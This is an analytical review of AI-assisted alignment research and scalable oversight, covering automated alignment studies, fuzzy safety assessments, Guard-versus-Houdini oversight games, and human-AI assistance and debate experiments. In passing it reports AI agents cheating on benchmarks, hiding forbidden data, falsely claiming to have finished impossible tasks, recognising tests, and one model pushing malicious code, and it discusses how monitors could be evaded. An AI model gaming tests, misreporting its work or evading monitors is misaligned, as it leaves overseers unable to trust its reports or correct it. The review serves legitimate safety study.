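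The same study includes a small version of Carlsmith's safety loop. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose among more than 50 attempts, so the 65% probably overstates how well the early version behaved. Sonnet 5 was also not much weaker than the model it supervised, scoring 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index against the early version's 158.

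In both studies, some agents tried to cheat. In April, one noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer. Another was supposed to get a model to predict whether code was correct, but instead ran the code and read off the result. The researchers caught and disqualified both entries.

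By August, AI did much of the checking for cheating. One Claude monitor read each method's code before the experiment could run, and another compared the code with a plain-language description that the agent had to write in advance. After the runs, monitors searched the full records and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Some agents had tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of the flagged methods was among those the study reported as its best. The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitors detected, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying very hard to hide it.

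Together the studies give the optimists a fair amount of support. In the April study, the agents worked on supervision, which bears on oversight capacity. In the August study, they made models misbehave less, which reduces the need for oversight. But in both cases people had already chosen the problem and a way to measure success, and the agents would have had no score to improve if the error were one that no benchmark reveals.

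### Is there really a safety loop?

Some researchers think the safety loop can't get started. Carlsmith quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that the plan has an "ordering error" because developers need aligned AI systems before they can safely and effectively use AI for alignment. As of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, doubted that people could solve the alignment problem at their current level of ability either, and wanted to enhance human intelligence first.

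Carlsmith accepts much of this worry, including that people might be unable to tell good safety research from bad, that a model that wanted power might do honest work on capabilities while sabotaging work on safety, and that a model capable enough to be useful might also be capable enough to escape control. But he thinks there may be a period in which models can do valuable research and still have no realistic way to overpower humanity, and that it would be foolish to give up on their help before making a serious attempt to use it. The two studies show that models can already do some useful alignment research even if they sometimes cheat, but not that the same safeguards would hold against a model intent on sabotage.

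One could also accept that AI helps with safety but deny that the help compounds. Capabilities research improves the models that do it, and companies earn money from each round, but safety research gets the better models' labour only if somebody decides to allocate it. Neither of the 2026 studies took a model that the agents had improved and showed that it did the next round of safety research better. Carlsmith also notes that if developers hold capabilities back, safety research stops receiving better AI researchers.

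If a company always gives a fifth of its AI labour to safety, however, the labour available for safety grows at the same rate as the labour for everything else. Whether oversight keeps up then depends on how useful an hour of AI labour is for safety compared with capabilities, and on whether the company maintains that share when a competitor is close behind. Underinvestment is one of the practical failures that Carlsmith worries about most.

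An hour of AI labour could at first contribute much less to safety research than to capabilities research, because models may learn the skills that safety research needs later. Carlsmith separates research by how people evaluate it. In much capabilities research, they check whether a number went up. In ordinary science and a good deal of alignment research, they run experiments or check proofs. But some alignment research is closer to philosophy, where no experiment is decisive and people can only think the argument through. Models are easiest to train where feedback is quick and clear, so they could become excellent at making new models more capable well before they can judge an argument that a new model is safe.

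Chen and colleagues expect a version of this problem in their own area of research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each experiment took half an hour. Harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and studying those would take many long and expensive runs. They warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

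In software, the ability to write code and the ability to check it seem to have arrived fairly close together. By mid-2026 many people at Anthropic thought Claude's code was about as good as their own, and Claude could find bugs that the company's engineers had missed. But software comes with tests, and a wrong answer often causes a visible failure, so one would expect checking to keep up most easily there.

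Carlsmith proposes that AI systems begin with the alignment research that experiments can settle, then use the results to build better ways of checking the rest. For example, they could study when a model that behaves well on checkable tasks also behaves well on uncheckable ones. This takes time, and a fast capabilities loop might not leave enough. He suggests that if the world can manage only a limited slowdown, slowing down may do the most good in the "sweet spot" where models can do a great deal of safety work but can't yet overpower people.

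## The view that assistance speeds review without making it more reliable

AI systems could do a great deal of honest safety research and still leave people too confident that the next model is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, describes how this could happen. It focuses on research that looks convincing and survives review but contains serious errors. It deliberately sets aside the danger that AI systems sabotage the research. It also excludes the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next model, since people would then at least know that they had failed.

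If this view is right, a review assistant could help people get through research far faster but add little assurance, because it would approve many of the wrong answers they would have approved themselves.

### From fuzzy tasks to a false safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a company running a safety loop in which people and AI agents together study whether the next generation of agents is safe. Their research produces an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, the company puts the new model to work. The estimate also has to be calibrated, so that if a company gives many models a 1% chance of scheming, about 1% of them turn out to be schemers.

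The argument then goes as follows.

1. Producing a safety assessment involves tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.
2. Agents that learn from human judgements pick up the same errors, and human reviewers approve them.
3. Even if every individual result is sound, whoever combines the results can become far too confident by treating them as independent.
4. In most fields later events expose such errors, but here the event that exposes the error may be the catastrophe itself.
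5. So a company could release a dangerous model after extensive checks that all seemed to show it was safe.

The first step depends on a distinction Jan Leike drew in 2024 between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have answers that experts can verify and agree on. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria for success. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph even if they can't define what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues focus on *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which they define as tasks "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

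The word "systematically" matters because, if every reviewer finds the same bad argument persuasive, ten approvals are worth little more than one.

One such task is deciding what a safety test shows about behaviour outside the test. Researchers cannot safely give a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or smaller models with deliberate flaws. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a case in which Google DeepMind used substitute tasks to argue that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme. A later analysis found that the results only weakly confirmed the stronger claim that the model lacked the relevant stealth and situational awareness in real use.

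Experts can also agree on a test result and disagree about its cause. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why newer models had behaved better than Mythos 5 in a safety evaluation. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could the models recognising that they were being tested. Asking the models why they behaved as they did may not help much. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people in a test were simulated, and saw similar results in other companies' models.

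### Why the errors could be harder to find than human ones

Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. The most important is probably optimisation pressure. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.

Suppose agents produce 1,000 results containing 100 errors, half of them obvious and half subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they miss 50. Training then removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, which leaves 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. Reviewers now catch 9 errors instead of 50, so the research looks more than five times as clean, but they still miss 41. If the agents also produce twice as many results, reviewers miss 82 errors, more than before the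 training.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might name an experiment file "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could read the name and realise what the researchers were looking for. Reviewers could fix this in seconds but might never check for it, since a human colleague is unlikely to make the same mistake. Agents built from the same model are likely to share blind spots. The volume of their research pressures reviewers to hurry and makes connections between results harder to trace. Eventually agents may rely on concepts that people can't follow, in which case no amount of reviewing time would help.

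Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from April 2026 as evidence that models already produce work that looks better than it is. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. These results show that models sometimes fake success, but the testers could catch the deception because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures don't measure how many errors escape review when nobody knows the answer.

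Full research projects also provide some encouraging evidence. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents invented or misreported results five times in total. Their supervising agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. A reviewer can check for such errors by comparing the claim with the data. It was less clear how to judge a negative conclusion that the agents may have reached too early. Some of the people involved thought this resembled reward hacking, but it did not meet the study's definition.

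### Why later research might not correct them

Science has recovered from many errors of judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects errors like this, although it works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

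*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) argues that alignment may be at a disadvantage because of the feedback available to researchers. They often have to choose between feedback that is safe and feedback that is direct. Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about its effects on patients, while giving it to patients is more informative but could kill them. AI companies can get fairly safe and direct feedback on capabilities, because a bad research idea eventually leads to a disappointing benchmark score or lost revenue, and the company can then try something else. Getting equivalent feedback on alignment would mean releasing a misaligned superintelligence and retraining it after observing the resulting disaster.

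Carlsmith agrees that this test is off limits but argues that experiments can still be useful. Before we hand Bob a butcher's knife, we can be confident that he won't stab anyone with it, because we know other things about him. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a direct test counts. But our confidence in Bob also comes from long experience of other people with knives, and nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that could take over the world.

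Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. Researchers can therefore still learn by trial and error when mistakes do limited damage. The argument that trial and error fails applies fully only once an undetected error could be irreversible, and it includes no estimate of when that will be.

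### A hundred experiments with one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how sound results can add up to an unsound conclusion. They imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a new model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the model looks safe. But all ten might assume the same theory of why AI assistants behave like people, in which case they would all fail if that theory were wrong.

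A made-up case makes the effect easy to calculate. A company initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming. It runs experiments that a safe model always passes. A scheming model passes half the time if it can't tell it is being tested, and every time if it can. The company's reviewers have time to check 10 experiments. With an AI assistant they check 100, and the assistant correctly confirms the code, the statistics and that the model passed every time.

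| Experiments reviewed, all passed | Estimated chance of scheming if the experiments are treated as independent | Estimate allowing a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong | Correct estimate if the assumption is known to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 12% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% | 20% |

The assistant increases the number of experiments reviewed tenfold, but the careful estimate in the third column hardly changes. It can't fall below about 2.4%, however many more experiments of the same design the company runs. If the model can recognise the tests, as in the last column, all 100 experiments together provide no evidence. A company that treats them as independent will still be almost certain that the model is safe, and rechecking individual experiments won't reveal the problem.

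An assistant could still help by looking for the shared assumption. If one new experiment cut the chance that the assumption is wrong from 10% to 5%, the estimated risk would fall to about 1.2%, a far greater improvement than the last 90 experiments achieved. But someone first has to notice the assumption and judge how likely it is to be wrong, and the 10% in this example is already a fuzzy judgement.

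Three papers can depend on one another as a group even if no two of them are related, and a new ability in the model can invalidate many results at once. Asking an agent to pick out a few key papers makes the results easier to combine, but the conclusion then depends on which papers the agent picks.

Safety tests overlap in practice. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and found that three underlying factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Good scores on all eight benchmarks therefore provide less evidence than eight independent results would. This kind of overlap is manageable because researchers who have measured it can correct for it.

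Companies already have to combine evidence in this way. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, one of the eight main claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, about earlier models, deliberately bad training processes, the training it actually used and its tests of the new models. It rates none of the four more strongly than "unlikely", so together they can justify the stronger conclusion only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken the evidence from both earlier and new models. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but it is hard to say how much independent assurance that adds.

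Engineers who write safety arguments for other systems have not solved the problem either. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) presents a way to calculate how doubts about individual pieces of evidence affect the main conclusion, but leaves a systematic treatment of dependent evidence for future work.

### The proposed remedies

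Bowkis and colleagues reject simply training agents on more human approval, because that approval is an unreliable guide on these tasks. They see two better options, but neither is ready.

Developers could train agents on a similar task that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may only learn to predict the results of bad tests. And if people can't judge the new experiments, they can't directly measure whether the skill carried over.

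Scalable oversight would break a hard judgement into easier ones. This helps if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole. But some parts will remain hard to judge, such as how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately flawed model apply to the real one. Putting the parts back together is also difficult. Debate was designed for claims that follow from a chain of deductions, whereas a safety assessment combines many uncertain and related estimates.

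One research project that Bowkis and colleagues suggest would have agents replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture most of its insights. People could read these properly and would have fewer results to combine. In another, one team of agents would hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team helped people find them. This would at least show which errors each kind of review misses.

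### How much of oversight is like this?

Much oversight work has clear criteria for success, or is at least easy to supervise. Whether a program passes its tests can be checked objectively, and the August study of automated alignment research used a benchmark to judge whether each fix worked. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason such research is comparatively safe to automate, and contrast it with the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. But Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though benchmarks can measure common failures.

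Crisp tasks can also contain fuzzy decisions. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviour to look for and how to interpret what it finds. Models seem weaker at these decisions. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

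Nobody seems to have measured what share of oversight consists of hard-to-supervise tasks, and the share may not matter very much. Even if 95% of the checks are clear-cut and an assistant does them perfectly, the decision to release a model may still depend on the other 5%. For ordinary software, the hard-to-supervise part is often small, and engineers can undo a bad release. The view that assistance adds speed without reliability is therefore much less convincing for everyday code review than for judging whether a powerful new model is safe.

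### Do people do any better on their own?

Experts disagreed about safety assessments before AI agents wrote much of the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. In a separate review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found several places where the reasoning was not strong enough.

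Keeping AI out of the research would therefore not make a safety assessment reliable. Bowkis and colleagues need to show that delegating the research to AI makes the assessment less reliable, and their five reasons are plausible but mostly untested. No study they cite compares how many serious errors remain after review in human and AI alignment research of similar difficulty.

People might also protect themselves by trusting AI research less. If they know that it contains hidden errors, they can let a thousand AI papers change their minds only as much as ten good human ones would. They would learn much less from the extra research but would not become overconfident. This seems a likely outcome if companies are careful, and it still fits the view that throughput rises faster than assurance. Deciding how much less to trust AI research is difficult, because reviewers who find fewer and fewer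 errors will be tempted to trust it more, even if the remaining errors have only become harder to see.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith replies that automated experimental research can improve the methods for judging non-experimental research, because many of those methods can be tested experimentally. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether an assistant helps people find them.

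Bowkis and colleagues recommend very similar experiments, so the two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Some of this work has begun. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges were more accurate after hearing two models debate than after hearing a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. METR's September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 included a benchmark of conceptual argument, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (METR, 2026), so researchers are finding ways to score at least some work of this kind. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) still describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, with little testing at scale, and says it is too early to rank oversight methods for agents in everyday use.

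The reply refutes the claim that people have no way to improve their judgement on fuzzy tasks. Experiments with known answers can show that a review method doesn't work, and agents could run a great many. The experiments can also estimate how often a reviewer misses particular kinds of error, which is far better than counting approvals.

It is weaker on whether a method that passes these experiments will work where nobody knows the answer. Somebody had to think of each planted mistake, while Bowkis and colleagues worry about mistakes that nobody recognises. Deciding that the two kinds are similar enough is another judgement that is hard to supervise. Carlsmith himself says that a safety case is partly a conceptual project, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of this work themselves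 to build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers.

That hope is reasonable for models whose work experts can still follow, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that the same methods would work on models far beyond those experts. He doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split it into small parts and listened to AI systems debate it. String theorists could at least discover such a failure, but if the research were beyond them too, they would have to judge the method by how well it had worked on easier problems.

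## Whether oversight grows as fast as the systems it oversees

People disagree about whether AI assistance will let oversight keep up, even when they agree that each new model helps with review. Their disagreement is about how much a given rise in capability adds to oversight capacity and how much it adds to the demand for oversight.

### Two growth rates

A formula can only illustrate the disagreement, because nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose demand for oversight grows in proportion to C^α and capacity in proportion to C^β, where C is the capability of the most advanced models. The ratio of capacity to demand then changes in proportion to C^(β − α). The table sets α at 1, so demand grows tenfold whenever capability does, and starts the ratio at 1.

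| β | Capacity after a tenfold rise in capability | Ratio after a tenfold rise | Ratio after a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 10 times | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 15.8 times | 1.58 | 2.51 |

A company with a fixed number of human reviewers and no AI help is in the top row. With β = 0.8, the company's capacity grows more than sixfold, and it could truthfully say that its oversight had never been stronger, even though each unit of demand would get only 63% of the oversight it got before. Whether oversight keeps up depends on which exponent is larger, so it isn't enough to know that capacity and demand both grow.

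The formula does not include time. If α and β are equal, the ratio stays the same whether capability rises tenfold in one year or in ten, so slower development would not improve it. If β is smaller than α, slower development only postpones the decline, unless people use the extra time to build capacity in some other way. The formula assumes that a new model starts helping with oversight as soon as it adds to the work. If people must test the model before using its help, the help arrives later than the work, and the speed of development does affect the ratio.

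If oversight falls short of demand and both grow at the same rate, the gap between them grows at that rate too. Suppose a company needs 100 units of oversight and achieves 80, which leaves a gap of 20. After both grow tenfold, it achieves 800 of the 1,000 units it needs, and the gap is 200. If each missing unit lets faults through at a steady rate, ten times as many now get through.

Demand need not grow as fast as capability. If stronger models make far fewer serious mistakes, α could be well below 1, and a modest β would be enough.

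### Oversight as a game between unequal players

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring these growth rates. It treats oversight as a game between AI models in which the Guard tries to keep control and the Houdini, usually the more capable side, tries to get past it.

Engels and colleagues rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts each side's chance of winning. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. The researchers gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They measured general ability by the models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of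 two models' answers.

Engels and colleagues proposed that skill at any one game rises in a straight line with general ability, with a plateau at each end. Below some minimum, a little more ability makes no difference because the player still can't play, like a toddler at chess. Skill levels off again once the player has mastered the game, which happens quickly in noughts and crosses. They tested this on a simple game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the predicted line, with some deviations among the weaker models.

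The slope between the plateaus is the number of points of game skill a model gains for each point of general ability. In the party game Mafia, five villagers try to identify the secret killer. Models got better at both roles as their general ability rose, but the villagers' line was steeper, so detection improved faster than deception. In Debate, the two debaters were the Houdinis and the judge was the Guard. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. On another set of questions, the lines were mostly flat for both sides. In one of the four games Engels and colleagues studied, the Houdini's slope was steeper than the Guard's.

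These slopes correspond closely to the exponents in the illustrative formula. If every 400 points of general Elo counts as a tenfold rise in C, and the Guard stays a fixed distance behind the Houdini, the odds that the Guard wins change in proportion to C raised to the power of the Guard's slope minus the Houdini's slope. So oversight gets easier as capability rises in some games and harder in others, and no single pair of exponents describes them all.

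### Overseeing in successive steps

In what Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, a weak overseer supervises the strongest model through a chain of models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the strongest model is 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill to either side. If the game gives a Guard a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, overseeing the strongest model in a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or about 58% together. With four steps, the overall success rate falls to 52% because every step must succeed. If the game instead gives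 equal players equal chances, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Smaller steps help in this example only because the game favours the Guard.

Using the lines they had fitted for each game and the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
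| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than it is, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. Although Debate had the more encouraging slopes, its judges were barely better than chance at this gap. Success rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

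Researchers have never run such a chain, and these percentages are calculated from single games. They assume that the fitted lines continue without reaching a plateau and that a mistake at one step doesn't make the next more likely. Failures could easily compound if a flawed model oversaw its successor. The models were deceptive only because they were instructed to be, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently. Chatbot Arena votes partly reflect which answers people like, so they are an imperfect measure of general ability. The tests used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now far from the frontier.

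The percentages are best read as a worked example of how to estimate a safety loop's reliability, and researchers would need to measure the inputs again for realistic tasks. The games test only whether an overseer wins a single contest, so they bear on assurance but not on the volume of work. Every Guard was also an AI model, whereas companies still want people to make many of the final judgements.

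### People with an AI adviser

Early experiments on people were encouraging. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people multiple-choice questions that were too hard for both them and the model advising them. Cotra had proposed this design the year before. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the participants' and that of experts, whose answers show whether the participants succeeded.

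People working with the model clearly did better than either alone. On specialised exam questions, people scored 57% alone and 75% after chatting with the model, whose own best score was 66%. On questions about a 5,000-word story, with five minutes to answer, people scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, which scored 67% by itself. But the results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one unusually strong participant from each group. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which would be impossible when overseeing a new model.

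*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found a less promising explanation for the exam results. People who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well by giving their own answer when they knew the subject and accepting the model's when they didn't. That strategy works only when people know things the model does not, which happens less often as models improve.

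To test this, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know, including evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. In their first study, 192 people answered two-choice questions before and after talking to a model they knew was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In the second study, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. The half who also received the model's suggestions on what to look up scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

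A test of whether people still provide oversight in assisted review has to look at the cases where the model is wrong. This is a more demanding standard than overall accuracy. If a model is right 95% of the time, a person who approves everything is also right 95% of the time, so measured accuracy will rise as models improve even if the reviewer contributes nothing.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected an unusually large set of judgements, from 416 people on 3,957 items related to AI safety, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous or a model was lying. Groups of three people voted on each answer. Without help they were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

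Claude assisted people by suggesting up to three answers with reasons, in random order. Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with Claude's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's help. But on the items Claude got wrong on its own, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without its suggestions to 20.6% with them. On the items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Per 1,000 items, people working alone would have corrected about 127 of Claude's 347 errors, and people with its suggestions would have corrected about 71. The comparison between groups was not randomised, so the assistance may not explain the whole drop.

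People also missed more unsafe plans when a model helped them. They recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Claude's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's, although both models' help made them better at recognising safe plans. Shi and colleagues also tried many automatic rules for choosing between the human's answer and the model's. Even when they picked the best rule in each case after seeing the results, the combination was on average slightly worse than the better of the two sources.

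An assistant that finds evidence without giving a verdict may avoid some of this damage. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker alone was right about 87.7% of them. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the researchers replaced its answers with people's majority votes on the 280 sentences about which it was least confident, and to 91.3% when the voters could also see the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations. On these 280 sentences, the evidence helped people when the fact-checker was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict led people to accept its mistakes.

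This is one of the best results for human and AI cooperation, but the method has a built-in limit. About 125 of the fact-checker's roughly 236 errors were in sentences on which it was fairly confident. The method always keeps the fact-checker's answer on such sentences, so people could not have corrected those errors. The benefit of assistance was also temporary. By a later round, practice had raised the average rater's unassisted accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full verdict with a confidence score made them less accurate.

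### Debate and criticism

If a single adviser tends to lead people into its own mistakes, an opposing adviser might counteract this. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this in experiments with 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, a proposed form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Each participant chose between two statements, read an exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of the model defended opposite statements in three short turns each. In the comparison group, participants could question a single copy that defended one statement, which could be the false one.

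Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Because the debate group started ten points lower, the nine-point difference at the end probably reflects the benefit of debate better than the sixteen-point gain. With two options, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

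AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. For most other models, accuracy did not change significantly when they judged without being told to hold a particular belief. AI judges did better in an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). After debates, models that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

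*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version of debate in which a strong model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge's score averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Compared with letting the strong model defend its answer unopposed, adding the critic improved this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two.

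Criticism helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. When both conditions held, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A single round of criticism worked about as well as a longer debate and costs less. With only five pairs, the two conditions are a promising hypothesis, and they have not been tested on work that a program can't check.

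### A stronger assistant and a stronger author

As models become more capable, they get better at criticising text, but their own mistakes get harder to find. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and co-authors that found both effects in larger models. Suppose unaided reviewers caught 60% of an old model's mistakes but catch only 40% of a new model's, because they are subtler. A new assistant that raises the figure to 55% would help those reviewers a lot, but they would still catch a smaller share than before.

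None of the experiments on people described here varied the two strengths separately, so they can't show which effect is larger. Tests in which weaker AI models were the judges provide some related evidence. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and co-authors found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with a stronger single adviser and became less accurate as a result. Carro and colleagues cite the same work for the opposite effect in debate, where stronger and more persuasive debaters helped judges reach the truth. But those debaters could read a text that the judge could not, so part of the benefit came from quoting it.

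Whether oversight keeps pace therefore seems to depend on what the AI assistant does. A stronger adviser that only recommends an answer may well make human judgement worse, because its recommendations become more convincing whether or not they are right. A stronger critic has a better chance of helping, and in Elasky and colleagues' tests the pairs that benefited were the most capable ones. But as models improve, fewer human reviewers will be able to check the critic's claims. A strong critic can more easily meet the other condition, being better than the judge, but that alone would not be enough.

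Better presentation could help people keep their own judgement. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people who saw arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but no better overall. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) found a much larger effect among people deciding which legal provision a piece of illegal online content violated. When the AI was wrong, their odds of choosing correctly were 11 times as high with "evaluative" assistance, which is meant to help people weigh the options themselves, as with a conventional AI explanation. For example, if 20% were right with the conventional explanation, 73% would be right with evaluative assistance. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 4 to 28 times. Offering alternatives does not always help. In Shi and colleagues' study, seeing three suggestions from Claude left people worse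 at correcting its errors.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Almost all of these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers can't calculate accuracy without an answer key. Shi and colleagues considered more than 40 datasets and kept eight, partly because they needed answers that were at least 90% reliable. The evidence on assisted judgement is therefore thinnest for open-ended work, where no test or answer key can show whether a result is good and where oversight may be hardest.

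In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. They point out that most tests of whether AI can improve itself use the verifiable kind. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that progress on these tests may be a poor guide to progress on open-ended tasks.

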